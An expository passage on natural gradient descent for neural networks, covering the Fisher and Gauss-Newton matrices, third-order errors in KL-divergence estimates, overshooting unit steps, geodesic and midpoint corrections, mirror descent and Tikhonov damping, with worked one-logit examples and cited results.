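Many optimisation methods choose a step by minimising a quadratic model of the loss,

$$M(d) = L(\theta) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top B\, d$$

where B is a curvature matrix. If B has only positive eigenvalues, the minimum is at d = −B⁻¹g. Gradient descent with learning rate 1/β fits this pattern, with B equal to β times the identity, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. Newton's method uses the Hessian H, the most accurate choice close to the starting point. But H can have negative eigenvalues, and then M has no minimum, because it predicts ever larger improvements for ever longer steps in some directions.

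For a network, the chain rule splits H into two parts. Let ℓ be the loss on one training example as a function of the logits z, let H_ℓ be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the logits, and let J be the Jacobian of the logits, as before. The gradient of ℓ with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ∇_zℓ. Differentiating this product again and averaging over the training set gives

$$H = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\!\left[J^\top H_\ell\, J\right]}_{G} \;+\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\, \nabla^2 z_j\right]$$

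The matrix G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, while the other term contains all the curvature of the logits as functions of the parameters. We would get the same G by replacing the network with its linear approximation at θ and computing the Hessian of the loss there. For the usual losses, ℓ is convex in the logits, so neither H_ℓ nor G has negative eigenvalues.

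### Why the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix

G has the same form as F = E[JᵀF_R J], where F_R is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution, but with H_ℓ in place of F_R. So F = G if H_ℓ = F_R for every example and we average both matrices over the same inputs.

This holds whenever the loss is the negative log-probability of the label and the logits are the natural parameters of an exponential family. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose log-probabilities have the form

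$$\ln r(y \mid z) = z^\top T(y) - A(z) + c(y)$$

Here T(y) is a list of numbers that depends on the outcome y, and z is the list of natural parameters. A(z) is the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and c(y) doesn't involve z. Differentiating −ln r twice with respect to z removes the term that is linear in z and the one that doesn't contain z:

$$H_\ell = \nabla^2 A(z)$$

These second derivatives do not depend on the outcome y, so averaging them over outcomes drawn from the model leaves them unchanged. Since that average is F_R, we have F_R = ∇²A(z) = H_ℓ, and hence F = G.

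For softmax with cross-entropy, zᵀT(y) is the logit of the class that occurred, and A is the ln Σe^z from the previous section. For squared error, r is a normal distribution with mean z and variance 1. Expanding −½(y − z)² gives zy − ½z² − ½y², so A is ½z² and H_ℓ is 1. Pascanu and Bengio checked the sigmoid and softmax cases directly, while Martens gave the general argument. Pascanu and Bengio also concluded that Hessian-free optimisation (2010) and Krylov subspace descent (2012), both introduced as approximate second-order optimisers, were implementations of natural gradient descent because they used G as their curvature matrix.

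The condition about natural parameters is easy to break by accident. This happens if we treat the sigmoid as the last layer of the network, so that the network's output is p and the loss is −ln p. In the one-logit model at p = 0.01, with outcome 1 observed, the second derivative of the loss with respect to p is 10,000 and the derivative of p with respect to θ is 0.0099, so G is 0.98. The Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H are both still 0.0099. Unlike F, G depends on where we draw the line between the network and the loss. Following an earlier recommendation by Nicol Schraudolph, Martens counts the softmax as part of the loss, which makes G equal to F again and usually brings G slightly closer to H.

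In some models the equality fails in a way that favours F. Consider a network that predicts both the mean of a normal distribution and the logarithm of its variance. If the predicted mean is 0, the predicted variance is 1 and the observed value is 2, the two matrices are

$$H_\ell = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_R = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

H_ℓ has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is not convex in these outputs and the standard definition of G does not apply. The definition of the Fisher matrix does not require convexity, and Martens recommends using it instead.

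### A step size of one

When F = G, we can use F as the curvature matrix in the quadratic model of the loss. The model's minimum is at d = −F⁻¹g, which is the natural gradient step with a learning rate of exactly 1. This sets the step length, which the metric argument left unspecified.

At that minimum, the quadratic models predict the same value, ½gᵀF⁻¹g, for the fall in the loss and for the KL divergence. In the example above, this value is 0.50 nats for the unit step (2, −4). The loss actually falls by 0.566 nats, from 0.693 to 0.127, and the divergence from the old model to the new one is 0.434 nats. Although the two quadratic models use the same matrix, for this step they underestimate the fall in the loss and overestimate the divergence.

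Martens also rewrites the unit step as a fitting problem. Each training example has an ideal change in its logits, which is the change that would minimise a quadratic model of that example's loss if its logits could be set independently of the other examples'. The unit step is the parameter change whose effect on all the logits, according to the linearised network, comes closest to those ideal changes, with F_R measuring the distance. In the example, the ideal change is −2 for x = 1 and 2 for x = 3. Two parameters are enough to produce both exactly, so the unit step does. With a third input, they could generally only approximate the ideal changes.

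The fitting problem always has a solution, even when F has no inverse. If several parameter changes fit equally well, the convention is to take the shortest, which is the same as replacing F⁻¹ with the pseudo-inverse.

### What the Fisher matrix leaves out

F differs from H by one term, the curvature of the logits weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. This term is zero if the logits are linear in the parameters, as in the two-parameter classifier, where F and H are identical. It is also zero if the derivatives of the loss are zero, which with squared error means the network fits every training example perfectly. With cross-entropy the derivatives are p − y, which get small as the network becomes confident and correct on the training labels.

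Elsewhere the missing term can be bigger than F. Take the smallest possible two-layer network, which has an input of 1, one weight u in its first layer and one weight v in its second, so that its output is uv. Train it with squared error to output 1, starting from u = v = 0.1. The output is 0.01, the derivative of the loss with respect to it is −0.99, and

$$F = G = \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & 0.01\\ 0.01 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}0.01 & -0.98\\ -0.98 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

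If both weights rise together, the true curvature is −0.97, while F gives 0.02. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the true curvature is 0.99, while F gives zero. F therefore misses positive as well as negative curvature, so it is not a safe upper bound on H.

The off-diagonal −0.99 comes from multiplying two weights in different layers, not from any smooth activation function. Putting a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged) between the layers would not change it, because u is positive. ReLU networks therefore have this missing term too.

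The natural gradient leaves out negative curvature, which can help. From u = v = 0.1, a Newton step moves both weights to −0.002, close to the saddle point at zero, and slightly increases the loss. The natural gradient points in the right direction, towards u = v = 1, but a full unit step would take the weights far past that point.

Martens offers several reasons why G might be a better choice than H for networks, under a heading that calls them speculation:

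- Negative curvature cannot last. The loss is bounded below, so a downward curve must eventually flatten out, and a model that extends it indefinitely will be wrong about long steps.
- Each example's contribution to G has no negative eigenvalues, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel. This makes G easier to estimate from a small batch.
- The sign of the network's own curvature depends on the derivatives of the loss at every unit, which may change often during training. The curvature in G never changes sign.

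Martens cites three groups, in 2002, 2010 and 2012, that found G worked much better than the Hessian, H, for training networks. The theory does not explain this, because convergence proofs usually assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the solution, and no matrix does better than H on an exact quadratic. Any advantage G has must therefore come from the parts of the loss surface that this assumption excludes.

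### Asymptotic efficiency

The best-known theoretical result about the natural gradient concerns how well it uses data. Suppose the model, with unknown parameters θ*, generated the training examples. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of θ* (one that is right on average) from k independent examples has an error covariance matrix of at least F⁻¹/k. Maximum likelihood reaches this bound as k grows, but it needs all the examples at once.

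Amari proved in 1996 that natural gradient descent also reaches the bound while using each example only once, provided that the learning rate at step t is 1/t. The simplest case is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, where F = 1 and step t moves the estimate 1/t of the way towards the t-th example. The estimate is then the running average of the examples, which reaches the bound.

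Without F, the 1/t schedule can be far too slow. If the variance is 100, the gradient is 100 times smaller, and the estimate moves only 1/(100t) of the way towards the t-th example. After a million examples, about 87% of the initial error remains. Multiplying the learning rate by 100 would fix this for one parameter, but with many parameters each direction may need a different factor, which F⁻¹ provides.

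Martens lists the conditions for the result. The proof assumes that training converges to the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It requires F to be an average over the whole training distribution at every step, not over a small batch. It also assumes that the model can match the data distribution exactly. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Amari suggested that this efficiency might remove the long plateaus common in network training or make them less serious. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which describes training close to the optimum, because plateaus happen well before that.

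A more damaging objection is that ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate does equally well with much less computation, if the average of all the parameter settings it passes through is taken as the answer. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky showed in 1992 that this average is also asymptotically efficient. For a quadratic loss, Martens bounds the excess loss after k steps by a term that depends on gradient noise and a term that depends on the starting point. The leading noise term is the same whatever matrix multiplies the gradient. Bigger steps in some direction add noise there, but they also make successive parameter settings less correlated, so more of the noise averages out, and in the limit the two effects cancel exactly.

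The matrix matters in the starting-point term. For the loss ½(100a² + b²), with each method using the largest learning rate that the theorem permits, an initial error along b contributes 10,000 times as much to the bound for averaged gradient descent as for a method that uses the exact curvature. This term shrinks as 1/k² while the noise term shrinks as 1/k, so it eventually becomes negligible. But most training runs end long before then, and large batches reduce the noise further. The practical case for the natural gradient is therefore that it quickly reduces the error from a bad starting point, which is not the subject of the efficiency theorem.

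### Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Until 2019, the theory of how fast natural gradient descent converges covered little beyond quadratic losses and networks without nonlinearities. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gave the first rate for nonlinear networks, with squared error and more parameters than training examples. F is then usually singular, so they used the pseudo-inverse. Let f be the list of the network's outputs on all n training examples, y the list of targets, and J the Jacobian of the whole list. The step is

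$$d = -\alpha\, J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} (f - y)$$

To first order, the natural gradient step d changes the outputs by Jd = −α(f − y), so every error shrinks by the same fraction α. Gradient descent changes the outputs by −(α/n)JJᵀ(f − y) instead. The factor JJᵀ, which the natural gradient cancels, makes errors shrink slowly along its eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

Zhang and colleagues needed two conditions to prove this. The Jacobian at the start must have full row rank, so that any small change in the outputs can be produced by some small parameter change. It must also stay nearly constant over a large region around the starting point. If both hold and α is not too large, the squared error after k steps is at most (1 − α)ᵏ times its initial value, and training reaches a global minimum.

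They then showed that a two-layer ReLU network with random initial weights satisfies both conditions with high probability if it is wide enough and only its first layer is trained. The permitted learning rate is a constant, whereas in similar proofs for gradient descent it is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With infinite width, a learning rate of 1 fits the training data in a single step. The required number of hidden units grows as n⁴, other things being equal, so twice as many examples need sixteen times the width. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, n⁴ is about 10¹⁹.

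The paper also includes a small experiment on two MNIST digits, 4 and 9, using networks with two hidden layers. With 6,000 units per layer, the natural gradient step moved the outputs almost straight towards their targets, as the theory predicts. The paper contrasts this with a network of 100 units per layer.

*Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent* (Karakida and Osawa, 2020) extended the analysis to infinitely wide deep networks with every layer trained. It showed that several approximations to F, including the widely used K-FAC, converge as fast as the exact matrix under suitable conditions. One of these approximations discards every entry of F that links parameters in different layers. Each layer's part of the step then corrects the whole error by itself, which makes the total correction L times too large in a network with L layers.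 Dividing the learning rate by L removes this excess exactly.

Keeping more of F can make the method worse. When Karakida and Osawa also kept the entries linking neighbouring layers, the method worked for networks of three or four layers but broke down at five, eight, eleven and so on. In their experiment on 100 MNIST images with layers 4,096 units wide, the five-layer network's loss exploded as they reduced the damping (a positive term added to the matrix to restrain the step) towards zero.

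These results complicate the geometric explanation of the method's speed. Matrices that measure parameter changes quite differently from F produce the same path through the space of training outputs. They lead to different final parameters and different predictions on new inputs, although test accuracies in the paper were comparable. Under each matrix, all the training errors shrink at the same rate, which doesn't require the Fisher metric.

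Both papers rely on the network staying close to the linear approximation computed from its initial Jacobian. If a network is exactly linear in its parameters and the loss is squared error, then the loss is quadratic, the KL divergence is exactly ½dᵀFd, and F is the same everywhere. All three approximations are then exact, and a single step is enough for the same reason that Newton's method solves a quadratic in one step.

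The two-weight network shows how far a narrow network can be from this regime. Starting from u = v = 0.1, the stability condition requires the Jacobian to change by less than 0.024 anywhere within a distance of 21 from the starting point. The Jacobian changes by 1.27 on the way to the solution at u = v = 1, which is only 1.27 away.

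## Why one large step departs from the quadratic prediction

The Fisher matrix F can vary with the parameters even when the Jacobian is constant. In the one-logit model the Jacobian is always 1, yet F is about 25 times larger at p = 0.50 than at p = 0.01. The formula ½dᵀFd uses only the value of F at the starting point, so its prediction is badly wrong for a large enough step. The one-logit model is simple enough that we can calculate the error exactly.

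### The third-order terms

In an exponential family with a single natural parameter θ, the log-probability of outcome y is θT(y) − A(θ) + c(y), where A is the log-normaliser. In the one-logit model, y is 0 or 1, T(y) = y, and A(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ).

The first derivative, A′, is the mean of T, and the second, A″, is its variance, which is also the Fisher information. The third, A‴, is the third central moment of T, which measures how lopsided its distribution is.

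To get the KL divergence from the old model to the new one, average the difference in log-probabilities over outcomes from the old model. The c(y) terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta+d) = A(\theta+d) - A(\theta) - A'(\theta)\,d$$

This is exact for a step of any size. The right-hand side is the gap between A and its tangent line at θ, which is called a Bregman divergence. Datar and Ay (2025), in *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence*, use the same identity for distributions over any finite number of outcomes. Expanding A(θ + d) gives

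$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta+d) = \tfrac12 A''d^2 + \tfrac16 A'''d^3 + O(d^4)$$

For the divergence in the other direction we average over outcomes from the new model, whose mean is A′(θ + d):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta+d\,\|\,\theta) = A'(\theta+d)\,d - A(\theta+d) + A(\theta) = \tfrac12 A''d^2 + \tfrac13 A'''d^3 + O(d^4)$$

The two directions of the KL divergence have the same quadratic term but differ by ⅙A‴d³ at third order. With several natural parameters, A‴ becomes a three-dimensional array of third derivatives, but the cubic coefficients, ⅙ and ⅓, stay the same.

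A‴ is also the rate at which F changes with θ. The remainder formula in Taylor's theorem turns both divergences into weighted averages of F along the step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta+d) = d^2\!\int_0^1 (1-t)\,F(\theta+td)\,dt, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\theta+d\,\|\,\theta) = d^2\!\int_0^1 t\,F(\theta+td)\,dt$$

The old-to-new divergence weights F most heavily near the start of the step, and the new-to-old divergence weights it most heavily near the end. If F were constant, both divergences would equal ½Fd² exactly.

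In the one-logit model, A‴ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Dividing the cubic term by the quadratic term gives a relative error of about (1 − 2p)d/3 in the old-to-new direction and twice that in the new-to-old direction. When p is close to 0 or 1, a step of one logit therefore gives an error of roughly a third in the first direction and two thirds in the second. The true errors are somewhat larger when a rare outcome becomes more common, because the next term has the same sign. The table starts from p = 0.01.

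| Step (logits) | p after | Predicted divergence (nats) | Old to new, actual ÷ predicted | New to old, actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.00005 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0050 | 1.42 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 2.12 | 3.89 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 6.10 | 15.4 |

At p = 0.50 the cubic term is zero, so the formula is much more accurate there, with an error of 4% for a step of one logit.

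Adding the cubic term doesn't fix the prediction for the long steps. For the 4.6-logit step, it raises the old-to-new prediction from 0.10 to 0.26 nats, but the true value is 0.64. Starting from p = 0.50, the Taylor series doesn't converge for steps longer than π (about 3.14) logits, so adding more terms wouldn't make the prediction accurate.

### From 1% to 50%

In the bottom row of the table, an initially rare outcome rises to a probability of one half. We can estimate the size of this change using either logits or probabilities as the parameter.

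In logits, the displacement is 4.595 and F at the start is 0.0099, so the quadratic formula gives ½ × 0.0099 × 4.595² = 0.10 nats. In probabilities, the displacement is 0.49 and F is 1/(p(1 − p)) = 101, which gives ½ × 101 × 0.49² = 12.1 nats. Both calculations compare the same two models, but the estimates differ by a factor of 116.

| Measure of the change from p = 0.01 to p = 0.50 | Nats |
|---|---|
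| Quadratic formula, logit as parameter | 0.10 |
| Exact KL divergence, old to new | 0.64 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 0.94 |
| Exact KL divergence, new to old | 1.61 |
| Quadratic formula, probability as parameter | 12.1 |

The quadratic estimate in logit coordinates is too low because the Fisher information F grows 25-fold over the step, while the estimate in probability coordinates is too high because F there falls from 101 to 4.

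The Fisher–Rao distance avoids this problem. It is the absolute difference in ω = 2 arcsin √p, because F is 1 everywhere when ω is the parameter. The distance from p = 0.01 to p = 0.50 is 1.37, and half its square is 0.94.

The Fisher matrix is constant in this coordinate, but 0.94 still doesn't equal the KL divergence in either direction. Expanding half the squared distance in logits gives a third-order term of ¼A‴d³, midway between the corresponding terms of the two KL divergences, ⅙A‴d³ and ⅓A‴d³. A constant Fisher matrix therefore doesn't guarantee that the quadratic model is exact, because the KL divergence can still have higher-order terms in that coordinate, as it does here.

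Using predicted divergence to limit how much a training step can change a model can block a smaller change and allow a larger one. Suppose the limit is 0.11 nats, with the prediction calculated in logits. A step that takes a behaviour from 1% to 50% has a predicted divergence of 0.10, so it is allowed, but its actual old-to-new divergence is 0.64. A step that takes another behaviour from 50% to 73% has a predicted divergence of 0.125, so it is blocked. Its actual old-to-new divergence is 0.12.

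The underestimate gets worse for rarer behaviours. When a behaviour's probability rises from 0.01% to 50%, the logit formula predicts a divergence of 0.0042 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69 nats, about 163 times as much. So a small predicted divergence is weak evidence that a rare behaviour has stayed rare, unless we also know that its logit moved by much less than one.

The choice of divergence also affects the size of the gradient when the model gives an outcome too little probability. Suppose a model gives an outcome probability 0.01 and we train it towards a target of 0.50. The gradient of the KL divergence from the target to the model, with respect to the logit, is −0.49. The gradient of the squared Hellinger divergence, multiplied by four so that the two divergences agree for small differences, is −0.13. As the model's probability approaches zero, the KL gradient approaches −0.50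 and the Hellinger gradient approaches zero.

Jukić and Titov use this property in their self-distillation method, which replaces the KL loss from the experiment described earlier with a Hellinger loss. Because small changes can still accumulate over many steps, they also penalise the squared Fisher–Rao distance between the model's predictions and those of a recent checkpoint. In their tests, the Hellinger loss slowed this drift, and adding the penalty kept it under control.

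Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the full method raised average accuracy on outside mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 to 8.6 percentage points over the starting model. On problems from the training source, Qwen3-8B improved almost as much as it had with the KL loss. The method took 1.1 times as long as standard self-distillation and used 1.21 times as much memory. It also preconditions the gradient with an approximate Fisher matrix, so the overall gain cannot be attributed to the Fisher–Rao penalty alone.

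### A natural gradient step that overshoots

The same change in F can ruin a training step. Suppose half the training outcomes are 1s and the one-logit model starts at p = 0.01. The cross-entropy loss is 2.31 nats, and its minimum is 0.693 nats, at p = 0.50. The gradient with respect to the logit is p − 0.50 = −0.49, so a natural gradient step with a learning rate of 1 is

$$d = -F^{-1}g = \frac{0.49}{0.0099} = 49.5$$

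A change of only 4.6 logits was needed, but the step takes the logit to 44.9, where outcome 0 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the loss rises to 22.4 nats. The next unit step would move the logit by about 10¹⁹ in the other direction.

F is the exact second derivative of the loss in this model, so Newton's method would take the same step. The quadratic approximation predicts that the step will lower the loss by ½g²/F = 12.1 nats. The loss cannot fall that far, because it started at 2.31 nats and cannot be negative.

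For this target, a unit step from a logit of θ changes the logit by −sinh θ. This brings it closer to zero only if |sinh θ| is less than 2|θ|, which requires |θ| to be below about 2.18. Repeated unit steps therefore converge if p starts between about 0.10 and 0.90, and diverge if it starts outside that range.

If p itself is the parameter, the gradient is (p − 0.50)/(p(1 − p)) and F is 1/(p(1 − p)). The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the unit step is 0.50 − p, which lands exactly on the target from any starting point. Datar and Ay show that the same holds for any finite number of outcomes.

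Whether the probability or the logit is the better coordinate depends on the loss. If we instead minimise the KL divergence from the model to the target, a unit step in the logit coordinate reaches the target exactly, while a unit step in the probability coordinate moves p only from 0.01 to 0.055. The two losses nevertheless have the same minimum and the same quadratic approximation there.

### When the coordinates stop mattering

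With infinitesimal steps, natural gradient descent follows the same path in any coordinates. In the example, p follows 0.50 − 0.49e^(−t) whether we calculate the steps in logits or in probabilities, where t is the sum of the learning rates so far. The logit initially moves at 49.5 per unit of t, but by t = 0.1 its speed has dropped to 8.3 because F has grown more than fivefold. A single logit step with learning rate 1 keeps the initial speed throughout.

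The table compares p after one step from 0.01 at different learning rates with p after infinitesimal steps whose learning rates add up to the same total.

| Learning rate | Step taken in logits | Step taken in probabilities | Infinitesimal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.0163 | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
| 0.001 | 0.01050 | 0.01049 | 0.01049 |

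At a learning rate of 0.1, the two coordinates gave almost identical results in the earlier example, which started from p = 0.50, but here they give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten.

Martens gives a bound that explains the contrast. Let θ = ζ(φ), where φ is the new set of parameters and K is the matrix of derivatives of ζ. The natural gradient steps in the two descriptions satisfy d_θ = K d_φ, so they point the same way and agree to first order. After the steps, the two models differ by

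$$\zeta(\varphi + d_\varphi) - \zeta(\varphi) - K\,d_\varphi$$

If C bounds the second derivatives of the coordinate change ζ, treating ζ as linear over the step d_φ causes an error of at most ½C‖d_φ‖² in each parameter. The update is therefore approximately invariant only if ζ is nearly linear over the whole step, which a small learning rate doesn't guarantee. When ζ maps probabilities to logits, for example, its second derivative is zero at p = 0.50 and about −10,000 at p = 0.01.

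Martens also shows that the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher share this approximate invariance, while the Hessian generally does not. In the example, Newton's method moves the logit by 49.5 if the logit is the parameter. If p is the parameter, it moves p from 0.01 to 0.020, which changes the logit by less than 1. Shrinking the learning rate doesn't remove this difference, because the two steps differ to first order.

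A method that is independent of the coordinates is not necessarily fast. Datar and Ay compared natural and ordinary gradient descent with infinitesimal steps on distributions over three outcomes. The KL divergence from the target decayed at a rate of about 2.0 under the natural gradient, 0.5 under ordinary gradient descent in logits and 7 under ordinary gradient descent in probabilities. Rescaling the coordinates can give ordinary gradient descent almost any rate, but the natural gradient's rate stays at 2.

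The natural gradient's advantage appears with finite steps, because it shrinks errors in every direction equally, so no single direction limits the learning rate. The proof, however, linearises the updates around the target. Close to the target, natural gradient steps in logits and in probabilities are the same to first order. The 49.5-logit step starts much too far from the target for that result to apply.

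### Following the curved path

One remedy is to keep the natural gradient but follow a better path than a straight line in the parameters. Song, Song and Ermon (2018), in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, treat the method as a way of solving the differential equation

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -F(\theta)^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

whose solution is the path that infinitesimal steps would follow. The usual update is Euler's method, the simplest numerical solver: calculate the velocity at the current point and move in a straight line. Its accumulated error is proportional to the step size.

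The midpoint method is more accurate. It takes half a step, calculates the natural gradient there, then uses that gradient to take a full step from the starting point. Its accumulated error is proportional to the square of the step size, but the method needs two gradients and two Fisher matrices per step.

The other option is to follow a geodesic, the curve that counts as straight under the Fisher metric. A step along a geodesic does not depend on the coordinates, because the geodesic itself does not. *The information geometry of mirror descent* (Raskutti and Mukherjee, 2013) describes the usual natural gradient step as a first-order approximation to this geodesic step. It notes that the exact step is extremely difficult to compute in general, because it requires solving a system of second-order differential equations.

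Song and colleagues therefore add only the next term. If v is the natural gradient velocity and h is the step size, the update to parameter i becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + h\,v_i - \tfrac12 h^2 \sum_{j,k} \Gamma^i_{jk}\, v_j v_k$$

The coefficients Γ come from the derivatives of F, so the correction accounts for how the metric changes along the step. In the one-logit model, Γ = A‴/(2A″) = (1 − 2p)/2. This is positive when p is below 0.5, so the correction shortens a step towards larger p.

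When tested on the one-logit model, these corrections help but have limits. Each row of the table gives p after one step from p = 0.01, with the logit as the parameter.

| Method | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual natural gradient step | 0.0163 | 0.588 |
| Midpoint method | 0.0146 | 0.015 |
| Geodesic correction | 0.0154 | 0.0035 |
| Exact geodesic | 0.0155 | 0.115 |
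| Infinitesimal steps | 0.0149 | 0.057 |

At the lower learning rate, the midpoint method cuts the error relative to infinitesimal steps about sixfold, and the geodesic correction comes close to the exact geodesic. At the higher rate, the geodesic correction is larger than the step it corrects, so p falls instead of rising. Both methods are also local expansions, and they work only when the next term is small.

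Even following the exact geodesic does not correct for a bad learning rate. A unit step from p = 0.01 has a length of 4.92 under the Fisher metric, but the target is only 1.37 away and the edge of the space, where p reaches 1, is 2.94 away. A full unit step along the geodesic would therefore pass both the target and the edge, whatever coordinates we used to calculate it.

Song and colleagues checked invariance by fitting a gamma distribution, a two-parameter model of positive quantities, to 10,000 points under four parameterisations. Numerically exact versions of the continuous path and the geodesic method gave the same results under all four, but the usual natural gradient did not. The midpoint and geodesic corrections were less sensitive to the parameterisation than the usual natural gradient and converged faster.

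They then trained deep autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) on three image datasets, as well as a classifier of handwritten digits. Every correction made more progress per iteration than the usual natural gradient, but the midpoint method and the full geodesic correction needed about twice the computation per iteration. A faster version of the geodesic correction estimates the velocity from the previous update, so it solves only one linear system. It was usually the best or close to the best for a given running time, although the midpoint method did best on the classifier.

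Adding either the midpoint or the full geodesic correction to ACKTR, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses an approximate Fisher matrix, let it learn from fewer interactions in most of six simulated control tasks. This is useful in robotics, where running the simulator often takes longer than computing the update.

The geodesic idea came from work on nonlinear least squares in 2011, and a version for that setting has since been tested on larger problems. Jnini and Vella (2025), in *Dual Natural Gradient Descent for Scalable Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, train networks to satisfy differential equations. The residuals r are the amounts by which the network fails to satisfy the equation and its boundary conditions at sampled points, and the loss is half the sum of their squares. With J now the Jacobian of the residuals, the method calculates a Gauss-Newton step v, then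 finds an acceleration a from

$$J a = -\left.\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\, r(\theta + t v)\right|_{t=0}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v + \tfrac12 a$$

The step v is chosen to cancel the residuals under a linear approximation. The residuals' curvature along v leaves a second-order error, which the term ½a cancels. Solving for the acceleration a uses the same matrix as solving for v, so a direct solver can reuse its factorisation. The extra work is one more solve and one second directional derivative.

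Jnini and Vella compared versions with and without the correction, giving each 3,000 seconds on one graphics processor. The table shows the median relative error in the solution over ten random starts.

| Equation | Without correction | With correction | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 10 space dimensions | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.52 × 10⁻⁶ | −31% |
| Fokker–Planck, 9 space dimensions | 3.27 × 10⁻³ | 2.47 × 10⁻³ | −24% |
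| Kovásznay flow, 2 dimensions | 5.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.49 × 10⁻⁷ | +5% |
| Allen–Cahn, 1 space dimension | 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.13 × 10⁻⁶ | −25% |
| Poisson, 100,000 dimensions | 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ | −65% |

Both versions had the same time limit, so these gains already account for the extra time the correction takes. They are modest compared with the gain from using the Gauss-Newton matrix at all. On the heat equation, the optimiser Adam had an error more than 100 times that of the uncorrected method. The network for the Poisson equation had 12.8 million parameters, but each step used only 100 sample points, which kept the linear system small. Keeping it small is harder for language models because they have thousands of possible tokens at every position.

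### Mirror descent

Another remedy is to stop approximating the divergence. Mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin developed, chooses the new parameters by minimising a linear model of the loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. If the penalty is the exact KL divergence from the old model to the new one, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \left\{ g^\top \theta' + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\theta') \right\}$$

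Replacing the divergence with ½dᵀFd would give the usual natural gradient step. With the exact divergence, we can use the Bregman formula and set the derivative to zero, which gives

$$A'(\theta_{\text{new}}) = A'(\theta) - \alpha\, g$$

In the one-logit model, A′(θ) is p, so the update subtracts the gradient with respect to the *logit* from the *probability*. With a learning rate of 1, the new probability is 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50, which is the target.

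This is the same step that the natural gradient took in the probability coordinate. Raskutti and Mukherjee prove that mirror descent in one coordinate system is natural gradient descent in the other, provided that the penalty is a Bregman divergence. The proof is a short application of the chain rule. Because of this equivalence, mirror descent can take a natural gradient step without computing or inverting F.

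The unit step reaches the true minimum here because the loss, A(θ) − 0.50θ, differs from its tangent line at the old θ by exactly the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. Adding that divergence to the tangent line therefore gives the loss itself, so minimising the sum minimises the loss.

*Dual Riemannian Newton Method on Statistical Manifolds* (Zhou, Yano and Sugiyama, 2025) extends this pairing to Newton's method. Information geometry has a family of rules for which curves count as straight, indexed by a number usually called α (unrelated to the learning rate). In an exponential family, these curves are straight lines in the natural parameters when α = 1 and straight lines in the means when α = −1. The rule for α = 0 gives the Fisher–Rao geodesics. If a Newton step follows the curves for α, the method calculates the second derivatives with the rule for −α.

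The method provably converges quadratically close to a solution, so each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. For certain losses, α = ⅓ and α = −⅓ give cubic convergence, and the third-order terms may explain why. With one natural parameter θ, the coordinate for α = ⅓ changes with θ at a rate proportional to F^(1/3). In that coordinate, the third-order error of the quadratic formula vanishes for the old-to-new divergence. In the coordinate for α = −⅓, it vanishes for the new-to-old divergence. The paper's experiments use standard statistical models.

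Exact mirror descent is difficult for neural networks. The log-normaliser is convex in the logits, but the logits are usually nonlinear functions of the weights. No simple formula therefore converts a desired change in the probabilities for every input into a change in the weights, and there may be no set of weights that produces all those changes at once. Practical methods more often keep the quadratic model and use damping to keep the step short enough for the model to remain accurate.

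## Damping, line searches and trust regions

The simplest form of damping adds a penalty on the length of the step to the quadratic model of the loss. With g as the gradient and F as the Fisher matrix, the method minimises

$$g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top F d + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|d\|^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = -(F+\lambda I)^{-1} g$$

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Adding λI to F is called Tikhonov damping. F has no negative eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue of F + λI is at least λ and the inverse always exists.

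### What damping does to each direction

Adding λI leaves the eigenvectors of F unchanged and raises every eigenvalue by λ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ, damping therefore multiplies the natural gradient step by κ/(κ + λ). With λ = 0.1, a direction with κ = 10 keeps 99% of its step, one with κ = 0.1 keeps half, and one with κ = 0.001 keeps 1%. In directions where κ is much smaller than λ, the update is almost the same as gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ.

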